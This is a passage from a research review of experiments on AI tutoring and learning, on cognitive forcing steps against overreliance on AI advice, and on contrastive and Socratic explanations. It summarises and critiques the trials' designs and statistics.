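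Liu and colleagues put more weight on willingness. They suggest that seeing an AI finish a task in seconds changes people's sense of how long it should take and makes working alone feel like more of a burden. Each use would then make the next more tempting. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), which reports three experiments with 2,691 people, supports part of this. People overestimated how much time and effort AI would save them on simple tasks. After using it, they overestimated the time savings even more and chose it more often. These findings are about beliefs and choices, so they don't show whether people then give up sooner when working alone.

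People who have missed practice but still want to succeed should be slower or make more mistakes, while people who have lost patience should skip or rush. In the first fraction experiment, the AI group skipped 9 percentage points more of the problems than the control group and got 8 points more of them wrong after trying. In the repeat, both differences were 3 points. In the puzzle experiment, people who had had cheap help were slower but just as accurate, which suggests lost practice rather than lost patience. But Wu and colleagues paid for every solved puzzle, while Liu and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, so the money may have kept people trying. A trial could settle this by paying a random half of the participants for correct answers in the final test. If people are mostly less willing to try, the loss should shrink in the paid half.

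The results of the reading experiment could reflect a difference in skill as well as in willingness to persist. Answering five questions doesn't make anyone a much better reader, but most of the questions followed the same template, asking how one author would respond to the other, and the control group had more practice at working out what kind of answer was expected.

Liu and colleagues argue that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. Evidence is mixed on whether people who use AI overestimate themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI raised people's scores by about 3 points while they overestimated their performance by about 4. The Turkish students did not notice that they had learned less. But the programmers who used AI rated their learning lower than the control group did, and some wrote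 that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. In a small study of a statistics course, *Beyond Access* (2026), students with unrestricted AI tended to underrate themselves, while those without AI tended to overrate themselves. People who underrate themselves might give up early, and people who overrate themselves might be careless. To test this, researchers would need to ask people to predict their performance before the unaided test, then compare those predictions with how they fail. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues report such predictions, and researchers can't get them from platform logs.

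A delayed test would also help separate these explanations, because impatience might pass overnight, but a skill that people never built would still be missing a month later. Liu, Shen, Wu and their colleagues all tested people in the same session. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by Barcaui (2025) that found lasting losses in performance among undergraduates after AI-assisted coursework. Missed learning is a more likely explanation for a lasting loss than temporary impatience.

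## Trials where open access helped or restriction added little

Several randomised trials conflict with the rule that the experiments so far might suggest, that giving answers harms learning and withholding them protects it. Contractor and Reyes gave undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject. Those who could use ChatGPT freely did better on a test afterwards, without ChatGPT, than those who had no AI.

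The trial involved 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student drew one of three topics (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR), received a short introductory text, and wrote an essay of about 500 words while learning about the topic. Roughly half worked in labs where every computer had an ordinary ChatGPT account open, running GPT-4o. The rest could search the web but not use AI. Everyone then took a five-question multiple-choice test without help. About a week later, they returned without knowing they would be tested again. They answered ten questions and wrote another essay, all on their own.

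Students without AI got 56 percent right on the first test, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD). On the second test, students without AI got 50 percent right, and access added 3.9 points (0.21 SD). The second gain falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.07). Students with access also wrote better second essays, by 0.24 SD, with similar uncertainty. These averages include the roughly one-third of students with access who never used their ChatGPT account. For students who used ChatGPT because they were given access, Contractor and Reyes estimate test score gains of 0.41 SD immediately and 0.30 SD a week later.

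The immediate gain is harder to interpret because students in the AI labs were more likely to break the rules by looking things up during the first test. Excluding students whom supervisors caught lowers the effect to 0.24 SD, and excluding those who later admitted to cheating lowers it to 0.15 SD. Supervisors saw no cheating in the second session and no student admitted to any, so the smaller delayed gain doesn't have this problem.

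Both groups studied for about 33 minutes. Students with AI spent a little less of that time writing and a little more reading and searching, which may be how they learned more. They also judged AI's effect more accurately than the Turkish students had. When the researchers asked how much access had changed their score on the second test, they guessed 3 points on average, which was close to the truth. Students without AI guessed that access would have raised theirs by more than 25 points.

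### Having AI explain and having it write

Students with open access could ask ChatGPT for explanations or have it write the essay. A research assistant read the chat logs and grouped the students who had used it by how they did so. The table compares each group with the students who had no AI, in standard deviations.

| Use of ChatGPT | Students | First essay, with AI | Test a week later | Essay a week later |
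|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining, or commenting on their own writing | 46 | +0.09 | +0.24 | +0.23 |
| Some of each | 20 | +0.89 | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| Doing the writing | 7 | +1.50 | −0.24 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT write for them handed in by far the best first essays, but they had no advantage when they worked alone a week later. Contractor and Reyes had predicted this with a simple model in which explanations make study more productive and delegating the essay gives students less reason to study.

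The pattern is plausible, but seven students are too few to establish it. The 95 percent interval for their score on the second test runs from about 1 SD below the control group to 0.5 SD above. When the researchers had a language model sort the same logs, it put 18 students in the writing group instead of seven. Students also chose how to use ChatGPT, and the seven got 43 percent right on a short pretest of their topics, compared with 27 percent for the students who asked for explanations.

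The 20 students in the middle row had ChatGPT do some of the writing. They had the highest scores of the three groups on the first test and did about as well as the explanation group on the second, which is some evidence against the idea that AI-written text spoils learning.

### Making students wait, and giving only hints

*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) tested whether restricting AI adds anything, in an experiment with 334 students at a laboratory in Berlin. The researchers assigned students to restricted and unrestricted versions, and predicted in a preregistration that restriction would help.

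In a trial by Fischer and colleagues, students had 25 minutes to study seven pages of an introductory economics textbook, then took a 25-question multiple-choice test and were paid for correct answers. One group had only the text. A second also had a GPT-4 tutor that looked up relevant passages in the course material before answering. A third had to read alone for ten minutes before getting the same tutor. The researchers reasoned that students need some grasp of a text before they can ask good questions about it, and that those with a tutor from the start would turn to it too soon.

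The students with unrestricted access scored 0.34 SD above the text-only group. Those who had to wait scored 0.13 SD above it, which could easily be chance. These two results don't establish that waiting did harm, because one effect can be statistically significant and another not without the two differing significantly from each other. Compared directly, students with open access scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait (p = 0.066), which implies a 95 percent interval from about zero to 0.42 SD. The paper's abstract calls this difference significant, while its results section calls it marginally significant, which is more accurate. The trial leaves some doubt about whether waiting made things worse, but its results are hard to reconcile with waiting having done much good.

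Students with open access read for nearly six minutes before their first question to the tutor, and asked more questions as time went on. Students who had to wait sent many questions when the tutor became available, then fewer and fewer. Fischer and colleagues think the waiting students had built up confusion that the other group could clear up as they read. But the waiting group also had only 15 minutes with the tutor instead of 25, and this could explain the result as well as the timing could. The waiting students also had to read first but did not have to attempt an answer, and the tutor would answer any question once it was available.

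Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared hints with answers more directly in a trial at the Technical University of Munich. They assigned 452 introductory programming students to do a 90-minute Java exercise with a scaffolded tutor called Iris, with unrestricted ChatGPT, or with no AI. Iris has access to the student's code and, according to *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), gives relevant hints without revealing answers.

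Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the control group, but neither had learned more, as measured by a supervised test without AI. Contractor and Reyes calculated effects of −0.07 SD for Iris and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT. The analysis covers only 275 of the 452 students, and this attrition could have unbalanced the groups. TUM's *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education* concludes that unrestricted AI may undermine productive struggle, while carefully constructed tutors can support students without replacing their effort. That may be true over a longer course, but the two AI groups' test results were nearly the same after this exercise.

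The wider evidence is more favourable to some kinds of restriction. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that randomly assigned learners to different ways of using the same AI tool, and in four of them the steered group did better on unaided tests. The Berlin trial also compared two ways of using one tutor, so it belongs with these six, although Contractor and Reyes did not include it.

Only three of these seven trials restricted the AI's help. Compared with unrestricted use of the same or a similar AI, hints raised exam scores by 0.18 SD in Turkey, where the tutor that gave hints also had teachers' solutions to work from. Hints made almost no difference in Munich, and the wait in Berlin either had no effect or lowered scores.

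The other four trials guided the students and did not change the AI. Hou and colleagues gave some of their 95 undergraduates a structured sequence of prompts for studying construction engineering, and that group scored 0.78 SD above students who used the same AI without guidance. Kreijkes and colleagues required secondary school pupils to take notes while using AI, which added 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Written advice on learning with AI added 0.22 SD in an experiment by Gallegos. Such advice added nothing in a trial by Franco and colleagues with students learning Esperanto at the University of Nottingham, although the students who got it pasted fewer questions into the AI.

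The evidence is therefore slightly stronger for giving learners something to do than for limiting what the AI tells them, but the largest of these effects comes from one small trial.

### A term with AI, and an hour with it

In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), teachers chose how students would use AI. The study ran for three semesters and covered 7,200 students. Its authors include Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu, who also worked on the Turkish trial. The researchers randomly assigned classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, to adopt AI immediately or one term later. They then compared how much each class's exam results had changed from earlier years.

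Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes that had adopted AI, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.59. An analysis that treats each class as one unit gives 0.26 SD. The researchers left out classes whose instructor, curriculum or exams had changed during the study, as their registered plan required. This keeps the exams comparable but could distort the result if adopting AI made instructors more likely to change their exams.

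The trial shows that AI can help over a whole term, but it doesn't support open access over restriction, because most instructors made students attempt problems and explain their reasoning before they received answers. Nineteen classes had coaching programs that asked Socratic questions. Others had students interview simulated clients or use AI to find course material, and the average class combined three such functions. One instructor changed the prompt several times to hold answers back, but "it kept giving out details and answering discussion questions."

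Li and colleagues say their trial is too small to show which designs worked. They credit the gain to letting instructors design their own tools. This is a reasonable guess, but they had no comparison group of classes using a centrally designed tool.

The tutoring sessions in the next trial involved far less design. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave students one hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam, with either one of 13 AI tutors or a human tutor on a video call. Each AI tutor was a general-purpose model given two short prompts, and it planned the lesson, wrote practice problems and taught by text chat. A control group spent the hour watching educational videos unrelated to the GRE. All 2,383 participants took a 27-question test before the session and a new one straight after it, alone.

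After adjustment for first scores, students with AI tutors gained about 6 percentage points more than the control group, or 1.5 to 2 more correct answers. The paper equates 4.09 points with 0.25 SD, so the gain was about 0.38 SD. Human tutors did about as well as the AI tutors overall, but when the question types were analyzed separately, the researchers could establish this only for the quantitative questions, not the verbal ones. The trial provides little evidence about withholding help, since no group had a more or less restricted version of the same tutor. It does show that a capable model with light instructions can teach something in an hour.

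Other course-length results are less encouraging. An October 2026 paper by Martyn Clark, Jennifer King Rice and others, listed in Stanford SCALE's collection of research on AI in education, compares sections of a single course. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and students' activity on the course website by 0.90 SD. CBS News, in *Students who used AI were happier in class, UMass study finds*, reported no measurable effect on test scores when one economics class could use AI with guidance and another could not, but two classes are too few to separate the effect of AI from other differences between them.

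The first of these results contrasts with the 19-university trial, where exam scores rose and Li and colleagues detected no change in engagement. Perhaps a course tutor helps students who keep up their other work but harms those who use it to do less of that work.

### Why the results differ

Contractor and Reyes estimate an average effect of 0.19 SD on unaided tests, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.29, across 14 earlier trials that compared students who had AI with students who had none. The trials included both restricted and unrestricted tools, and their effects ranged from the loss in the Turkish trial to a gain of 0.86 SD for the guided group in Hou and colleagues' experiment. The table compares the main trials on the features most likely to explain this range.

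| Trial | Study time | Comparison group | AI | Learners at the start | Unaided test | Effect in SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish high school | Fixed class sessions | Books and notes | GPT-4 | Teacher had just covered the topic | At once | Open −0.19; hints −0.01 |
| Middlebury | Up to 35 minutes, mostly used in full | Web search, no AI | GPT-4o | New to the topic | At once; a week later | Open +0.28; +0.21* |
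| Berlin | Fixed 25 minutes | Text alone, no note-taking | GPT-4 with course material | Had read one earlier excerpt | At once | Open +0.34; after a wait +0.13* |
| Munich | 90-minute exercise | No AI | Iris or ChatGPT | Introductory programming students | After the exercise | Open −0.01*; hints −0.07* |
| 19 universities | Students' own choice, over a term | Same kinds of course, AI a term later | Instructors' designs | Varied by course | Course exams | Mixed designs +0.32 |
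| GRE tutoring | Fixed hour | Unrelated videos | 13 models | Varied, but no near-perfect scorers | At once | Lightly prompted +0.38 |

*Could be chance by the usual 5 percent standard.

Study time is probably part of the explanation. Contractor and Reyes held it constant, and they warn that their result doesn't mean wider use of AI will raise learning, because students doing ordinary coursework may use AI to finish sooner. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people without AI worked nearly twice as long on one of the tasks, 11.4 minutes against 5.9. Right after the session, 22 of the 26 people without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 14 of the 29 with AI. The AI group learned less per task, though perhaps not per minute. Contractor and Reyes also cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which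 the exam losses from AI were concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest. Students who used AI but took as long as their classmates scored the same as them.

However, students can do different amounts of practice in sessions of the same length. The Turkish students also had set class periods, but many copied answers. In Nottingham, students with AI attempted fewer practice questions than those without it and did not learn more Esperanto.

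The choice of comparison group also makes some of these effects look more impressive than others, for reasons unrelated to the AI. The GRE students in the control group did no GRE study during the hour, so their result shows that an hour of AI tutoring beats an hour of something irrelevant, which a good practice book might also have done. The Berlin control group had a textbook but could not highlight it or take notes, which is a poor way to study. The Middlebury control group could search the web, which made the comparison harder for AI to win. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues set a still harder test in school mathematics by comparing AI tutoring with standard educational software. They conclude that AI tutoring can add value, but that its value depends on a structure that turns mistakes into chances to learn.

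Better models probably help, but they can't be the whole explanation, because the Turkish and Berlin trials both used GPT-4 and found opposite results for open access. GPT-4 often got the Turkish problems wrong, while in Berlin it could look up its answers in the textbook, so a model's reliability on the task matters more than which model it is. The fraction experiments showed that reliability doesn't remove the temptation to copy.

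What learners already know and what they are trying to learn may matter more. At Middlebury and in Berlin, students met new material and then answered questions about it, so a clear explanation gave them much of what they needed. In Turkey, the teacher had already explained the topic and students were practising problems, which unrestricted GPT-4 could solve for them. This contrast fits Koedinger and Aleven's view of the assistance dilemma. The Berlin tutor could also answer freely without doing the students' work, because they had nothing to hand in.

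The evidence for this explanation is suggestive at best, because no trial here varied both the task and the restriction. In the Berlin trial, students with low scores on an earlier test gained about twice as much from the tutor as those with high scores (0.35 SD against 0.18), but the difference could easily be due to chance. Fischer and colleagues found a sharper split by attitude. Students who said that avoiding boredom mattered less to them gained about 0.5 SD, while those who said it mattered more gained almost nothing. This result needs to be replicated, because it was one of five such comparisons and the analysis did not correct for multiple comparisons.

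Test timing could change the ranking of the designs too. The estimated gain at Middlebury roughly halved in a week, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that it shrank. Kazemitabaar and colleagues ran a trial with 69 young beginners learning Python, with or without AI. The groups did not differ on an immediate test, but a week later those who had used AI did 0.41 SD better at modifying code, a marginally significant difference. The Berlin and GRE trials tested people only once, within minutes of their study session. Exams in the 19-university trial came later in the course, but students could keep using the AI to revise. Nearly half of those who described what they valued about it mentioned practice and exam preparation.

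## Making people think before they accept AI advice

The trials so far mostly tested students, who were there to learn. People also ask AI for help with decisions, where the immediate risk is *overreliance*, or accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, *underreliance*, is rejecting advice that is right. Cognitive forcing steps, such as requiring people to record their own answer first, are meant to reduce overreliance.

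Making people think before they accept AI advice can help them reject some bad suggestions, but not all, and several designs have shown no clear benefit. There is much less evidence that people judge better afterwards, without the AI.

### From diagnosis to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where Pat Croskerry described cognitive forcing strategies for doctors in 2003. Many wrong diagnoses come from doctors who know enough but combine the information badly or settle too soon on a familiar answer. One remedy is to teach doctors about these errors in the hope that they will avoid them later. With a forcing strategy, a hospital intervenes during the diagnosis itself. It might require doctors to complete a checklist, pause before the final decision, or explicitly rule out one alternative.

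Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice, making people think before they accept it. They cite medical studies in which cognitive forcing improved diagnoses more than teaching did. But a forcing method such as a checklist may help a doctor only while the doctor is using it.

Buçinca and colleagues base their case for forcing people to think on *dual-process theory*, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Designers had hoped that explanations would help people spot mistakes in AI advice, but this only works if people think through each explanation, which takes effort. They argue that people instead form a general impression of how good the AI is, and that the mere presence of an explanation can strengthen this impression.

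### The meal experiment

To test forcing, Buçinca and colleagues showed photographs of meals to 199 American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. For each meal, people had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one with a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten, so someone guessing had roughly a 10 percent chance of picking the right ingredient and a 1 percent chance of getting both choices right.

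The researchers simulated the AI to control its mistakes. It identified the right ingredient to replace in 75 percent of meals. In the others, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrate. For instance, given a plate of rice, chicken and peppers, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the peppers.

Some people worked without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, which listed the ingredients it had recognised and gave the carbohydrate saving and flavour match for its four best replacements. A second version of this design added the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure. Three further designs gave the same explanation but added a forcing step:

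- *on demand*: the suggestion stayed hidden until people clicked a button;
- *update*: people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer;
- *wait*: a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Each design came with 12 scored meals, and the AI was wrong about three of them. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

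| | All meals | AI wrong | AI right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | 40% |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% | 72% |
| AI with a forcing step | 57% | 27% | 67% |

The paper gives no separate figures for meals where the AI was right, so the last column is an estimate worked out from the other two.

When the AI was wrong, people who got only an explanation did far worse than people with no AI. Forcing people to think before they accepted the advice recovered a little under half of that loss and cut the share who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64 to 48 percent. The benefit was smaller when people also had to choose the right replacement. They did so 9 percent of the time with forcing and 3 percent without it.

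Over all 12 meals, forcing made no detectable difference. People gained 19 points on the three meals where the AI was wrong, but this may have been largely offset by a loss of about 5 points on the nine where it was right. That loss could be due to chance. If both figures held at other error rates, forcing would improve overall accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than about one time in five. Forcing could still be worthwhile with a more accurate AI if its rare mistakes were dangerous, such as missing a drug allergy.

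The experiment found no detectable difference between the three forcing designs, so it doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting 30 seconds for the AI's.

### Who disliked it, and who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, though the dislike was mild. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64) but no more difficult. They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but both differences could be due to chance. The stronger evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted and liked their system least did best when the AI was wrong. However, sceptical people might both give low ratings and check more carefully, so this correlation doesn't show that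 a design has to be unpleasant to work.

The researchers also used four questions to measure *need for cognition*, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split people into a high half and a low half. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2 to 11 percent in the high half. In the low half it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance. Buçinca and colleagues therefore warn that forcing may widen the gap between people who like thinking and people who don't.

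The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. On the simpler question of which ingredient to remove, the two halves gained about equally, by 21 and 17 points. The researchers tested forcing within each half but did not report a test of whether the benefit differed between the halves. The halves differed more clearly in their ratings. People in the high half trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the plain explanations, although they benefited at least as much as the low half. People in the low half rated the two about the same.

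### Asking for a reason

None of these designs asked people to say why they agreed with the AI. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested that requirement in a data science course at an American university. Students wrote a short proposal for analysing educational data, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions for improving it. The researchers had instructed the model to make four suggestions sound and four flawed. The flawed ones cited an invented or misapplied theory with fictitious references, proposed an irrelevant source of data, drew an illogical conclusion from possible results, or recommended a structure that didn't suit a proposal.

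Of the 129 students in the main comparison, half had to accept or reject each suggestion, and the other half also had to write a brief reason each time.

| | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 81% | 65% | 16 points |
| Decision with a reason | 86% | 41% | 45 points |

Students who gave reasons rejected more of the flawed suggestions without rejecting more of the sound ones, so they were judging the suggestions better, not just doubting them more.

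Having students decide on each suggestion separately made little difference unless they also had to give reasons. Of the students who gave reasons, 16 percent accepted all eight suggestions. The figure was 31 percent for students who made separate decisions without giving reasons, and 32 percent for students who could accept everything with one click, as in many commercial writing tools.

The written reasons were often superficial. Students accepted flawed suggestions with remarks such as "worth adding", and some pasted the same phrase into several boxes. Some also rejected flawed suggestions for the wrong reasons. Of the students who rejected the invented theory, 18 said only that it was irrelevant or contradicted their argument, while 14 expressed some doubt that it was true. Students who reject a made-up theory because it contradicts their argument will probably accept one that supports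 it.

Tao and colleagues point out two other limits. Asking students for a reason may itself hint that something is wrong, although general suspicion should also have lowered their acceptance of the sound suggestions. And half the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally meet, so the 41 percent is a poor guide to how much bad advice they would accept in ordinary use.

### Weaker results elsewhere

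The kind of question matters, and its timing may matter too. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions meant to make people think about the plans that some AI tools now show before or alongside their work. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a mistake: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. Everyone first rated how ready the work was to use. Then one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, another had to say what would happen if a key step failed or changed, a third did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback on the AI's work.

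No forcing design differed significantly from the control group in overreliance, although according to the paper's abstract, asking about assumptions reduced it most effectively. Asking about assumptions did produce the lowest rate, but that rate was significantly lower only than the highest one, which came from asking what would happen if a step changed. The experiment therefore suggests that one forcing question may be better than another, but it does not show that either is better than none.

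The paper's statistical model contradicts its raw results, which makes the finding even harder to interpret. In the raw results, people who identified assumptions were more accurate than the control group. In the model, which adjusts for the task and for differences between people, their odds of accurate feedback were less than half the control group's. People also appear more accurate on plans with mistakes in the model, but less accurate in the raw results. The researchers may have coded the outcome the wrong way round in the model. People's own impressions don't settle the matter, because they rated the "what if" questions as more helpful.

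Another approach is to give *partial explanations*, which leave out some of the AI's reasoning so that people have to work out the rest. In their review of earlier research, Ghosh and colleagues count these among the designs that have reduced overreliance.

### Does forcing make people reject good advice?

If forcing only made people ignore the AI more often, it would replace overreliance with underreliance. The evidence is mixed. The estimates from the meal experiment do not rule out a small loss when the AI was right, but Tao and colleagues found no such loss. In the experiment on plans, the control group was the most likely to criticise work that had no flaws, though the differences could be due to chance. Underreliance is therefore a risk of some designs, and a forcing step that directs attention to the content of the advice may avoid it.

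Excluding those who accepted everything, students who had to give reasons typically spent nearly five minutes on their eight decisions, compared with two minutes for students who only had to decide. Three extra minutes on a proposal may be a good use of a student's time, but the same delay on every suggestion in a working day would probably lead people to paste in stock phrases, as some of these students already did. Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strongest forcing steps for the small share of cases where a program predicts they will improve the decision.

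Another way to reduce the burden is for the AI to give less advice. *AI abstention* is when a system sometimes declines to answer, for instance because it is uncertain. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested how people respond to it. In the study, 455 adults made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones. People always chose first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer, as in the update version of the meal task.

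The AI advised one group on every decision. For the other group, it showed "No advice available" on two of the middle four decisions. The instructions had told people that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but the researchers chose those two decisions at random. They counted how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, where both groups received advice.

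| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highly | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Abstention made the self-rated experts more willing to take advice. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that drop could be chance. People's responses to abstention depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy before seeing advice did not predict those responses.

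Underreliance appeared to grow over time among self-rated experts who received constant advice. When their own answer was wrong, they accepted the AI's correction 57 percent of the time early on and 41 percent later. Among self-rated experts whose AI sometimes abstained, the rate rose from 61 to 67 percent. The AI had given no bad advice, so its mistakes can't explain the first group's decline. These figures come from an exploratory analysis of only 182 answers.

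Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the mental burden of repeatedly weighing the AI's view against one's own. Self-rated experts reported less burden with abstention (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But in the researchers' model, lower burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance rose. People also reported their burden after the last decision, so it may have resulted from how they had handled the advice. Burden probably explains part of the effect, but most of it remains unexplained.

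The experiment can't show whether abstention reduces overreliance, because the AI always recommended a good option. In ordinary use, making confident people more receptive would help when the advice was right but could do harm when it was wrong. The researchers also didn't test whether people who had to make some decisions alone became better at making them.

### What people can do afterwards

None of the experiments with meals, proposals, plans or abstention tested whether people judged better later, without the AI or the forcing step. A student who has to justify each decision may reject an invented theory today but accept a similar one next week, when nobody asks her for a reason.

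Gajos, who had worked on the meal experiment, and Mamykina did test people's skill. They studied *incidental learning*, which is what people pick up about a task while doing it. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), Gajos and Mamykina's main finding was that recommendations with explanations did not improve people's own decisions, even when the explanations contained facts worth learning. People did learn when the AI gave only an explanation and left the decision to them. That fits the view that people skim an explanation once they have the answer.

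Removing the recommendation makes the AI less useful for the decision at hand, so Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues changed the explanation instead. A *contrastive explanation* compares the AI's choice with another one and explains the difference, whereas an ordinary explanation just lists reasons for the AI's choice. The comparison is most useful when the other choice is the one the person would have made, which the researchers predicted from the choices of earlier participants.

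Participants chose the best of seven kinds of exercise for fictional people. One of these fictional people, Natalie, is 62, retired and not very active. She wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and she likes indoor group activities. The AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation would be that pilates is gentle, builds strength and flexibility, and usually takes place indoors in a group. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build more muscle, but that pilates does more for flexibility. It left out every respect in which the two exercises were equally suitable, which drew attention to what people were likely to have missed.

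The analysis included 628 people. They made five choices alone, then 14 with or without AI, then five more alone. The AI was right about 71 percent of the time.

| Help with the 14 choices | Correct with help | Followed wrong advice | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with a likely human choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
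| Own choice first, then a contrast with it | 57% | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrasts with a likely human choice scored 8 percentage points higher working alone than people who had seen ordinary explanations. The difference is 0.35 SD (interval 0.11 to 0.60), or a little under half a question on a five-question test. Their accuracy while they had help was not detectably lower. People who had seen contrasts with a randomly chosen exercise got 41 percent correct afterwards, 6 points less than those who had seen contrasts with a likely human choice. This suggests that anticipating people's actual mistakes matters, but the difference falls just short of significance.

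The comparison with people who had no AI is less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues excluded anyone in the AI groups who scored below 20 percent, and they describe that rule only for those groups. The exclusions could have made the AI groups look better, but they should not much affect the comparison between kinds of explanation.

Better judgment afterwards did not come with less overreliance. Participants who had AI followed its wrong advice more than half the time, whichever explanation they saw. The study's design made this hard to avoid, because when the AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that most people would mistakenly have chosen and compared it with an even worse one. The explanation therefore supported a common mistake, and people had little reason to question it.

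The last row of the table is close to a direct test of whether committing to an answer first helps people learn. People who committed first scored 4 points lower afterwards than people who saw the contrast straight away, unlike in the word-pair experiments, where even a wrong guess helped people remember. The difference could be chance, but its interval extends to an advantage of only about 0.07 SD for committing first. People who committed first also felt less competent and less free in their choices. One reason committing didn't improve learning may be that people got an ordinary explanation whenever their first choice matched the AI's. Another may be that the contrast already prompts people to compare two answers, so committing adds little.

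Committing to an answer first did not reduce overreliance either, although the forcing steps in the meal experiment did. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues suspect that an explanation aimed at a person's own answer is especially persuasive, and that this cancelled out the benefit of thinking first. If they are right, an assistant that waits for people's judgment and then argues with it could make its mistakes harder to resist. The experiment could not test their idea because it had no group that committed first and then saw an ordinary explanation.

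How much people enjoy thinking, a trait called *need for cognition*, made no detectable difference to how much they learned from contrastive explanations. This is some evidence against the idea that only people who enjoy thinking can benefit. *Actively open-minded thinking*, a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view, may matter more. After seeing explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with a likely human choice, people who scored high on this trait got 52 percent right, compared with 42 percent for low scorers.

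The unaided test used the same seven exercises and came minutes after the practice, so it measured immediate near transfer. Some of what people learned was probably specific to exercise, such as that pilates improves flexibility. Knowing this would help them advise another retired beginner, but not notice when an AI is wrong about a credit card.

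## Assistants that ask questions in place of explaining

A contrastive explanation tells people why one answer is better than another, but a Socratic assistant leaves them to work that out. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, found that people spotted more bad arguments when an AI turned its explanation into a question. In a later fact-checking experiment, Socratic questions did not help. The most likely reason is that people can answer a question about an argument in front of them, but not one about a fact they never learned.

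Danry and colleagues used statements about socially divisive topics. Take an invented one: a hostel for migrants opened in May and burglaries rose in June, so the migrants must be committing the burglaries. An AI could respond in either of these forms:

- **Explanation:** the argument is invalid, because burglaries can rise after a hostel opens without the residents being the cause.
- **Question:** if burglaries rise after a hostel opens, does it follow that the residents committed them?

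An AI assistant's question can point to the same flaw as an explanation but leave out the verdict. An experiment with 204 people compared questions like this with explanations and with no feedback. The AI's analysis was always correct. People who got questions were better at recognising flawed statements than people who got explanations or no feedback. According to MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, questions also made people keener to check other sources before making up their minds.

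Surprisingly, questions did better than explanations from an AI that never made a mistake. Anyone who accepted every explanation would have been right every time, so people must have rejected or ignored some. They may dislike being told that an argument for their own side is bad, and find a question easier to accept.

People judged each statement with the AI's question on the screen, so the experiment measured assisted performance. The gain was in recognising flawed statements, which may reflect suspicion rather than discernment, because "does it follow?" sounds like a hint that it doesn't. Heikkilä's *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense* presents the method as a possible remedy for chatbots that state falsehoods as facts. The AI in the experiment was always correct, so the results can't show whether the method would work for that.

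### Questions that people couldn't answer

In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims. For each claim, people first answered true or false and said how sure they were. They could then ask for advice, which they did 77 percent of the time, and revise their answer.

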